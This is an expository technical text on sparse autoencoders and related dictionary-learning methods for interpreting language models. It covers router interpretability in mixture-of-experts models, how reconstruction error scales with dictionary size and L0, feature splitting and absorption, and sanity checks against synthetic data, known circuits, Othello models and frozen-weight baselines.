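In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer replaces the usual MLP block with several smaller ones, called experts, and a separate component, the router, sends each token to a few of them. The router scores each expert by multiplying the token's activation by a matrix, then picks the experts with the highest scores. An active latent therefore adds its activation times a fixed number to each expert's score, just as it does to the input of a later transcoder latent.

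*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested whether SAE latents could explain the router's choice of experts in two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. In gpt-oss-20b, latents predicted the chosen experts with an F1 score of 0.73, averaged over experts, which was much better than predictions from token statistics. (F1 combines the share of actual choices that were predicted with the share of predictions that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.)

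For each expert, Lasy and colleagues used an approximation to select the 20 latents whose removal would most affect whether the router chose that expert. They grouped the latents' descriptions into about 50 topics. Each expert's 20 latents covered 11.3 topics on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Random selection would give about 16.6, while the latents of an expert that dealt with a single subject, such as medicine, should fall under one topic. The latents were therefore somewhat related but far from limited to a single subject.

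Experts therefore seem to be polysemantic, like neurons. Lasy and colleagues suggest that subjects that share an expert interfere less with each other when they rarely occur together. They also point out that training encourages even use of experts. To achieve this when a batch contains only a few subjects, the router has to spread each one over many experts.

They then had a language model describe each expert from its selected latents, and tested how well a language model could predict the expert's use from that description. The score was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on token statistics. Latents thus partly explain why a token goes to an expert, which was previously hard to interpret, but they don't explain what the expert does with it. To learn that, a researcher would still have to examine the expert's weights or train a transcoder on it.

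### When "only routing" is a criticism

Choosing which tokens to attend to is part of a transformer's computation. In the Aunt Sally example it is most of the computation, because once a head attends to the right name, the model only has to copy it. Explaining that choice would explain the answer almost completely, even if every latent in the explanation tracked a position or a relation between words.

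In Xu's task, by contrast, an explanation of how the network finds the marked numbers would leave out how it adds them, so it would be fair to criticize that explanation as "only routing."

The best way to tell whether an explanation leaves anything out is to check whether someone could use it to work out the model's answer. For line breaks, someone who knew the character count, the line width, the length of the next word and how the model compares them could predict where the line would end. Knowing which component performs the computation is less useful, because attention heads can carry out the decisive step by choosing where to attend, as they do when they compare a character count with a line width, or a colour with a banana.

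Kamath and colleagues studied how Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Its heads attended to the option where a "correct answer" latent was active, and moving that latent to another option changed the model's choice. But when the researchers tried to trace how the latent had become active on 1945, reconstruction errors hid the inputs that came from the question. They had found how the model selects the option it has marked as correct, but not how it identifies 1945 as the correct answer.

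## Dictionary size, sparsity and reconstruction

Training a dictionary with more latents or raising L0 can reduce reconstruction errors, such as those that hid part of Haiku's answer from Kamath and colleagues. Either change also alters which latents the dictionary learns, so a smaller error does not always mean the latents are closer to the variables the network uses.

### How the error falls

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 small. These are the results for five of them:

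| Latents | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The third and fifth dictionaries have the same L0, so they show the effect of size alone. Eight times as many latents reduced the error by 22%.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, fitted a formula to this kind of decline, using TopK SAEs that they trained on GPT-4. For n latents, of which k are active, the error is

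exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

They divide the error by that of always guessing the mean, so it is an FVU. For k = 32 the formula simplifies to 1.49 n^−0.163 + 0.20. Doubling the dictionary lowers the first term by about 11% and leaves the second unchanged. The formula gives these values:

| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
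| About 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| About 17 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The last row is an extrapolation, and the formula holds only while k is small compared with the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, but including one made the fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, with pure noise as the extreme case. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds a similarly slow decline for embeddings of astronomy and computer science papers, where the error falls as n^−0.12 to n^−0.14.

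Large dictionaries are also hard to train, because many latents stop activating. Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million latents in 2024, but only 12 million stayed active. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error at the same k.

Later dictionaries have not been much larger, with up to 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about a million in Gemma Scope 2. A high L0 doesn't remove the error either. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on OpenLLaMA-3B and let 1,024 be active at once. The SAE still left 13.6% of the variance unexplained.

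Gao and colleagues warn against comparing reconstruction errors across dictionary sizes, because a larger dictionary has a looser bottleneck. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 224 more bits with 17 million latents than with 131,072. A dictionary with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1 but reveal no structure.

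### Splitting

As a dictionary grows, one latent can become several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, in a small dictionary and three in a larger one. One of the three responded to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 text that encoded ordinary characters.

Splitting lowers the error without raising L0. Suppose the activations for three kinds of base64 text share a part of length 1, and each also has its own part of length 0.5, with all four parts at right angles to each other. A single latent that outputs the average of the three activations leaves a squared error of 0.17 on every token. Three latents, one for each kind, leave no error, and only one is active on each token. A dictionary could also keep the shared latent and add three for the separate parts, but then two latents would be active on every token.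 Training for sparsity therefore favours one latent for each kind, with no latent for base64 in general.

The three latents describe real differences in the activations, so splitting doesn't necessarily introduce anything false. But a later layer that uses only the part they share now has three connections in a circuit diagram instead of one.

### Absorption

Splitting removes the general latent, whereas in absorption the general latent remains but stops activating in particular cases, because a more specific latent has taken over its contribution there.

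Take a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", with perpendicular directions g and s. Most S words produce the activation g, while "short" produces g + s. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature, and both are active on "short" with a value of 1. An absorbing dictionary keeps the latent for initial S, but its latent for "short" writes in the direction (g + s)/√2, with a value of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct "short" exactly:

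| Dictionary | Active latents on "short" | Sum of values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Absorbing | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

With the usual penalty of λ times the sum of the latents' values, absorption reduces the penalty by 0.59λ each time "short" occurs. If the penalty is λ times the number of active latents, absorption reduces it by λ. A simple encoder can implement absorption by computing the latent for initial S as the dot product of the input with g − s, which is 1 for other S words and 0 for "short".

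Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A Is for Absorption*. They looked for latents that track a word's first letter, and found one for initial S that did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead.

The general latent looks like a clean detector of words starting with S because nearly everything it activates on does start with S. Its gaps become visible only by checking S words on which it does not activate, such as "short". Ablating it would have no effect on "short", which could lead a researcher to think that the model does not use the first letter there. Larger dictionaries have more latents for specific cases and so more opportunities for such gaps. He et al. found that on the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, an SAE with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than one with 16,000. They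 suggest splitting and absorption as possible causes but did not test for either.

### Merged features and the wrong L0

A dictionary that is too small has the opposite problem. Suppose it has only one latent, and the activations contain two perpendicular features of length 1, a and b. Feature b is present on half the tokens that contain a, and on no others. If the latent writes only a, the squared error is 0 on half of the tokens containing a and 1 on the other half, an average of 0.5. If the latent writes a + 0.5b, the squared error is 0.25 on all of them.

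The latent now writes half of b even where b is absent. This happens because a and b are correlated. If b were present on half of all tokens regardless of a, the decoder's bias could supply the average amount of b, and tilting the latent would gain nothing. Sparsity plays no part, since one latent is active in both cases. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report in *Feature Hedging* that SAEs merge correlated features in this way when they have fewer latents than there are features, and that the merging is worse in narrower SAEs.

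Adding latents removes the need for such compromises but makes absorption easier, so no choice of size avoids both.

An L0 that is too low can also give the wrong directions, even when the dictionary has enough latents. Suppose the dictionary has two latents for the same data, but only one can be active at a time. Latents along a and b give a squared error of 1 on tokens that contain both features, or 0.5 on average over all the data, while latents along a and a + b give zero error. Training therefore produces the dictionary that has no latent for b. If two latents could be active at once, both dictionaries would reconstruct everything, so reconstruction error alone would not distinguish them.

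Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 is not a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. In their experiments, SAEs mixed features when L0 was either too low or too high, and they conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

The best L0 also differs between other measures. Gao and colleagues tested how well the best single latent in each dictionary predicted the labels in 61 classification tasks. On GPT-2 small, the scores improved as k rose and then got worse. Explanations based on simple token patterns fitted the latents less well as k rose, while the effects of ablating a latent became concentrated on fewer output tokens.

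Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pushed activations along the decoder directions of SAEs with different L0 values. Pushing along directions from the sparser SAEs changed the output more. This could mean their latents match the model's variables more closely, but a latent that mixes several correlated variables would also have a large effect.

### Whether any size gives the right units

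Researchers once hoped that a large enough dictionary would yield one correct set of latents. Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its latents breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity with separate methods.

To test whether a smaller SAE's dictionary is complete, Leask and colleagues use "stitching", which inserts a latent from a larger SAE into the smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the combined dictionary represents the same thing twice, so they replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE with their counterparts from the larger one.

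Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers used cosine similarity to classify them. In GPT-2 small, they counted a latent in the larger SAE as novel if its decoder vector had a similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller SAE. By this measure, 657 of the latents in a 1,536-latent SAE were novel compared with a 768-latent SAE. One of them responded to "make sure" and had no counterpart with a similarity much above 0.3. On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, while the larger one's rose by 0.29.

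Leask and colleagues went from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping the overlapping groups. Both steps reduced the error on average. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and their error did not come only from latents that were too coarse.

One way to test whether latents are atomic is to train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. In one experiment, this "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

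Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of these parts, and it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Large dictionaries therefore contain combinations of what small ones represent separately, as the colour-and-shape argument predicts when each input has one colour and one shape.

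The decomposition is incomplete, because the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A meta-SAE also favours sparse descriptions, like the SAE it analyses. It shows that a direction can be broken down into readable parts, but not that the network uses those parts instead of the whole. Some circuits might use the whole and others the parts, as with the elephant and its attributes.

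The evidence against a canonical dictionary size is stronger than the evidence about which latents are atomic. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found canonical units, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. They studied only two models and did not include very large SAEs.

The number of features may be easier to determine than the features themselves. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimate this number by calculating each latent's share of the total activity and taking the exponential of the entropy of those shares. Four equally active latents give 4, and the result is lower when a few latents dominate. They report that the estimate stabilises as the dictionary grows if training is suitably regularised. However, two dictionaries could give the same estimate without having any latents in common.

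### Curved features

A curved feature, such as the circle for the days of the week, can take up any number of latents, with each covering a shorter stretch of the curve as the number grows. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask whether curved features could use up the extra latents in a larger dictionary, which were meant to represent new features.

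They treat training as a division of N latents among the features. If feature i occurs with probability p_i, and L_i(n_i) is the loss on it when it receives n_i latents, training minimises

Σ p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ n_i = N

If a feature is simply on or off, one latent removes all of its reducible loss. If all features were like this, a dictionary of N latents would learn the N most common ones. But if a feature varies along a curve, each additional latent may reduce the loss a little more. Another latent for a common curved feature can then lower the total loss more than the first latent for a rare feature would.

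Michaud and colleagues assume that the ith most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when n latents are assigned to it. If β is greater than α, the number of features learned grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller than α, it grows as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features learned about fivefold. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary with 100 million latents learned 3 million features.

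Whether this happens in real models depends on α and β, and both are uncertain. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. Such variation is likely in real models, where a feature can be strong or weak, and Michaud and colleagues regard this as the best argument against a serious waste of latents.

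To estimate α, they looked at how often latents are active in two Gemma Scope SAEs. Ranked from most to least common, the frequencies fall with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which they take to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But by their definition the slope should equal −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless range. Neither estimate is reliable, because splitting and absorption also change how often latents are active.

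If many latents lie along one low-dimensional curve, neighbouring latents should have nearly parallel decoders. Few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs had a very close neighbour. In one of these SAEs, Michaud and colleagues found that when a latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour was above 0.97, the neighbour was always dead. Latents did divide up a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-break task, but only ten out of 10 million tracked the character count. Such curves can make a circuit harder to read without using up much of the dictionary.

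### Assumptions built into the encoder

The choice of encoder, like dictionary size and L0, affects what an SAE finds. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines which activations can switch a latent on in each common encoder, and derives from this the assumptions about the data built into that encoder.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose a model represents "warm" as values between 2 and 3 along a temperature direction, and "hot" as values above 3. A latent with a threshold of 2 is active for both, and no single threshold picks out "warm".

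TopK keeps only the k largest latents, so whether one is active depends on the others. This allows more complicated boundaries and lets TopK separate concepts by their angle. However, because k is fixed, a token with a one-dimensional yes-or-no feature gets as many latents as a token whose concept spans six dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU avoid this problem because their number of active latents can vary by token.

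Hindupur and colleagues report that SAEs missed concepts that violated the SAEs' assumptions, in both synthetic data and real activations. They designed an SAE, SpaDE, to handle both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, and it recovered concepts that the others had missed. Two SAEs with the same type of encoder may therefore miss the same concepts, so their agreement is weak evidence that they have found the model's own units.

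### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction error is a vector with its own structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict it from the original activation with a single matrix, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

If the dictionary has no latent for a feature, and the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, the resulting error is the activation's component along that direction, which a fixed matrix can compute from the activation. A fixed matrix can't reproduce the error from a latent that switches on at the wrong threshold, because that error appears and disappears abruptly.

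The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained across most layers and SAEs. Reconstructions in Gemma Scope are about 10% shorter than the activations, but this explains at most part of the predicted error. If it explained all of it, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, and their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

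The predictable part of the error was smaller in larger SAEs. At a fixed L0, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionary grew more than tenfold, and fell slightly in other layers. Raising L0 reduced the unpredictable part. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part contains features that a larger SAE would learn, while much of the rest may never become latents at any dictionary size.

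To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the unpredictable part left 59%. The second SAE's latents were also about five percentage points harder to interpret. Both differences are in the expected direction but small, and neither part was easy to reconstruct.

Engels and colleagues kept the decoder but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the active latents on each token. This reduced the total error by only 3 to 5% and left the unpredictable part of the error almost unchanged. In this test, at least, the simple encoder that Bricken and colleagues preferred loses little accuracy.

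The unpredictable part of the error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. If the unpredictable part persists at every dictionary size, even the largest dictionary would leave out something that later layers use.

### Why SAE errors change the output so much

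In the 2024 post *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original activations. For SAEs on the residual stream, the reconstructions caused a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random points did. The difference persisted when he replaced the activation at only one token, so it did not come just from errors adding up across the text.

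One possible explanation is that the SAEs systematically lose the information most important to the model's computation. Gurnee also raised a simpler explanation, that random directions make a poor comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and later layers are probably more sensitive to the directions with more variation. A random error spreads evenly over all directions.

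Suppose later layers respond equally to 100 of the 768 dimensions and ignore the rest. A random error has on average 13% of its squared length in those 100 dimensions. If an SAE error of the same size has 50% there, it will increase KL divergence nearly four times as much, because for small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the change. This can happen even if the SAE has lost nothing especially important.

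Lee and Heimersheim tested this explanation with a better baseline. They generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. Earlier work had used the difference between an artificial activation and the original one, but moving in that direction partly removes the original activation, which has a large effect by itself. Against the new baseline, the gap mostly disappeared in layer 6, where they tested several SAEs. In other layers the comparison varied considerably, and they don't explain why.

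Claflin has since found a gap of about three times in OpenLLaMA-3B. Because the comparison was again with evenly spread random errors, the result confirms Gurnee's measurement in another model but does not show that the errors are unusually harmful.

Claflin thinks SAEs leave errors because they omit how features combine. To capture these combinations, he trained another component to predict the SAE's error from its latents, which reduced the error by 23% and the gap from 2.99 to 2.1. But around 95% of the correction was a weighted sum of the latents, which the decoder already computes, so most of the improvement may show only that the original decoder was poorly fitted or used too few latents. The part that multiplied latents together reduced the gap by only 0.9% when tested separately, though it contributed more when Claflin trained everything jointly.

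Other evidence also suggests that a list of active latents does not fully describe an activation. Real activations in GPT-2 tend to sit on plateaus, where small changes hardly affect the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE latents lack these plateaus, even when they copy statistical and geometric properties of the real combinations. Which latents occur together, and how strongly, seems to matter in ways the dictionary does not record.

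### What a lower FVU does and does not show

Two dictionaries of the same size and L0 can be compared by their FVU on the same activations. The dictionary with the lower FVU preserves more of the activation, so it leaves less in the error nodes of an attribution graph. A path that would have ended at an error node may then become traceable. This is a practical advantage even if the latents are not the network's own units.

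A lower FVU does not show that the latents are more accurate. In the absorption example, both dictionaries have an FVU of 0. In the example where only one latent can be active, the dictionary with the wrong latents has the lower error. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often reconstruct the activations of untrained networks about as well as those of trained ones, so an SAE can reach a good FVU even when the network has learned nothing.

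A low reconstruction error also does not show that training has finished. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, in a small modular-arithmetic transformer, the reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, but dictionaries trained from different starting points kept becoming more alike for more than 1,000 epochs. A larger dictionary can lower the FVU and still make dictionaries from different runs less alike. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that two training runs share a smaller fraction of their latents as SAEs grow.

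FVU also failed to reflect a change in the model's output when He and colleagues doubled L0 from 80 to 160. The variance explained hardly changed, but the model's predictions generally improved. Even measures based on the output can mislead. Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions from their largest SAE into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to setting the activations to zero, but the model then performed only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

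Someone studying a particular behaviour can learn more by training dictionaries at several sizes and L0 values and comparing how they represent the same variable. If the latent for words starting with S activates on "short" in one dictionary but not in another, the difference comes from the dictionaries, because the network is the same.

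## Recovery of known features, random baselines and repeated training

When two dictionaries trained on the same network contain different features, comparing them doesn't show which one is right. With artificial data, researchers choose the features themselves, so they can check whether an SAE finds them.

### Artificial activations

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each artificial activation is a weighted sum of about 20 of them. In one version of the data, every feature is equally common. In the other, the most common appear in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, which imitates the long tail of rare latents in real SAEs.

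They trained four types of SAE, all with the right size (3,200 latents) and the right sparsity (a target L0 of 20). Besides TopK and JumpReLU, they tested BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens instead of on each token, and Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The table shows the share of true features that had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with at least one decoder direction.

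| Type of SAE | Equal frequencies | Varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three types that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. With varied frequencies, all four types explained about 71%, an FVU of 0.29.

Wrong directions can reconstruct activations well because there are so many of them. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with any given activation, so subtracting the component along it removes about 12% of the squared length. Repeating this for 20 steps, each time with the best direction for what remains, removes roughly 90%. An SAE's encoder can't search step by step, but the calculation shows that directions don't have to be the true ones to reconstruct well. Korznikov and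 colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its fixed limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

The low recovery rates with varied frequencies look less severe when weighted by how often the features occur, because the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. With the chosen frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. TopK therefore missed mainly features that hardly ever appear, while the other three types missed nearly half of all feature occurrences.

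The data differ from a network's activations in several ways. For example, the features are independent of each other, whereas real ones tend to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. They also ran the four types on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark with correlated features. With k = 100, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK but only 0.38 to 0.50 for the other three, which still explained 84 to 89% of the variance.

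In another respect, the artificial data are probably harder than a real network, because more features are active relative to the number of dimensions. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, overlaps between features add noise of about 0.45 to the dot product of an activation with any feature's direction. Even an encoder that used the true directions would give about 40 inactive features a higher value than a typical active one. If 160 of 73,728 random features were active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, only about five inactive features would get such a value. The experiment shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery, but its percentages do not carry over to language models.

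### A circuit with known variables

Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small provides a more realistic test, because it identified the variables that the network uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a dictionary directly from three of them: the name that appears once, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of each variable, they averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. An activation in the circuit is then approximately

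a ≈ average + v(single name is Mary) + v(repeated name is John) + v(single name comes first)

To change Mary to Alice, they subtracted the vector for Mary from the activation and added the one for Alice. They compared this edit with replacing the activation with one from a prompt that contains Alice. The edit succeeded if both led to the same next token.

An SAE has no latent labelled "Mary", so for each edit Makelov and colleagues searched for one latent to remove and one to add that would bring the activation closest to its target. A bad dictionary could do well on this test. For example, an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could replace the whole activation in a single swap without separating the variables. They therefore also measured how much of the activation each edit removed.

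The main SAEs were trained only on activations from these sentences. Plain ReLU SAEs gave reconstructions that preserved the model's behaviour, but much worse edits than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary, as did gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Freezing the decoder directions at their random starting values made the edits significantly worse, so training had found directions that matter for the task.

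This is good evidence that an SAE can separate variables a network uses, but the conditions were favourable. The sentences all follow a few templates, and the TopK SAEs had three active latents, matching the number of variables. Plain SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse than those trained on the task. Five of the six kinds of edit in the main comparison also change the order of the names, which the circuit uses to determine where to attend. Only one changes the name the heads copy to the output. The test is therefore better evidence about routing than about the content the heads move.

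### Othello

Board games also have known rules. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a straight line of opposing pieces between two of the player's own, and the player then turns the trapped pieces over. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a six-layer transformer on random games on a 6 × 6 board. In positions with k legal moves, 99.62% of the model's top k predictions were legal.

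Zhang then trained transcoders and SAEs with 8,192 latents for each layer and used decision trees to predict when each latent was active. A tree checks a short series of facts drawn from about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game, such as whether an opponent's piece is on square 8. The table shows the share of latents that a tree predicted with an F1 score above 0.99 or above 0.90.

| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | SAE, above 0.99 | SAE, above 0.90 |
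|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 85% | 35.8% | 50% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 76% | 28.2% | 61% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 68% | 20.7% | 64% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 49% | 15.4% | 64% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 58% | 10.2% | 59% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 71% | 6.8% | 43% |

The share falls steadily with layer depth at the stricter threshold but not at the looser one. However, Zhang notes that most of the good scores in the last layer come from deep, complicated trees that a person would struggle to understand.

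Even the strict scores may be too high, because Zhang calculated them on samples with equal numbers of active and inactive cases. If a latent is active on 1% of positions, and a tree is right 99% of the time on both active and inactive ones, the tree's F1 score on a balanced sample is 0.99. Across a whole set of games, half of the positions the tree labels active would be inactive, and its F1 score would fall to 0.66.

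The layer 0 latents that match rules so well mostly record the input rather than compute with it. One latent is active until someone plays on square 22 or 27, and another is active when the current move is on square 32. The network needs this information, but it only works out later which pieces turn over and which moves are legal. In layer 4, most of the latents Zhang couldn't explain seemed to be involved in working out which pieces turn over.

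Some of these latents do affect the model's output. Zhang swapped the values of two layer-0 transcoder latents, so that the latent for a move on square 18 was active instead of the latent for a move on square 32. The probability of a move that is legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%, and the total probability of moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. In layer 4, zeroing nine latents for an opponent's piece on square 8 raised the probability of a move that the piece made illegal from 0.02% to 7.37%. The same change in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. All six of Zhang's interventions used a single game, so they show that such effects are possible but not how common they are.

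A test like this also depends on describing the game in the terms the network uses. A linear probe on layer 4 recovered the board with 98.0% accuracy when the labels were "mine", "opponent's" and "empty", but with only 75.5% when they were "black", "white" and "empty". If Zhang had used only the second set, many useful latents might have looked meaningless. A more powerful classifier that combined 100 trees explained few additional latents. Neither method could explain the remaining 13% to 20% of latents, and Zhang thinks better descriptions of the game would help more than better classifiers.

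### Training with frozen parts

Nobody knows the true features of a full-sized language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore asked whether an ordinary SAE scores better than one that they had prevented from learning properly. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
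- In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions keep their random starting values, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

After 5% of ordinary training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, yet most of its decoder directions had barely moved. This observation led to the soft-frozen version.

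To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe each of 200 latents from the examples that activated it most strongly. A second model then used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the latent. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and its soft-frozen version 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

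For sparse probing, they picked the latent that best separated texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how well it classified new texts. For causal editing, they used a benchmark called RAVEL. It copies selected latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

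| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match the fully trained ones, but no single restricted SAE comes as close on both probing and editing as the scores they cite. The probing score, 0.69 against 0.72 for full training, comes from the SAE with a frozen decoder, and the editing score, 0.73 against 0.72, comes from the one with a soft-frozen decoder.

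RAVEL's editing score averages the success at changing the intended fact and the success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One frozen SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The fully trained SAE in the table scores 0.22 above 0.5, and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. This agrees with the poor edits that Makelov and colleagues got from frozen decoders in GPT-2. In Llama and in layer 19 of Gemma, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the small gaps between SAEs there may mean only that none of them could edit these facts.

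That leaves the soft-frozen SAE, which edits as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has almost no chance of lying within a similarity of 0.8 of any starting direction, and infer that the soft-frozen latents can't align with such features. However, the restriction leaves more freedom than this suggests. If r is a latent's starting direction and f is a feature at right angles to it, the latent can move to

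d = 0.8 r + 0.6 f

This direction meets the restriction and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder is unrestricted and can read f exactly. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn to detect a feature and write a large part of it. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, but the tighter limit still allowed a similarity of 0.31.

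The frozen decoder is a cleaner control, but its starting directions contained some information about the real activations. For the results above, Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as those activations. When the directions were instead spread evenly over the whole space, the variance explained fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and the probing score from 0.69 to 0.67.

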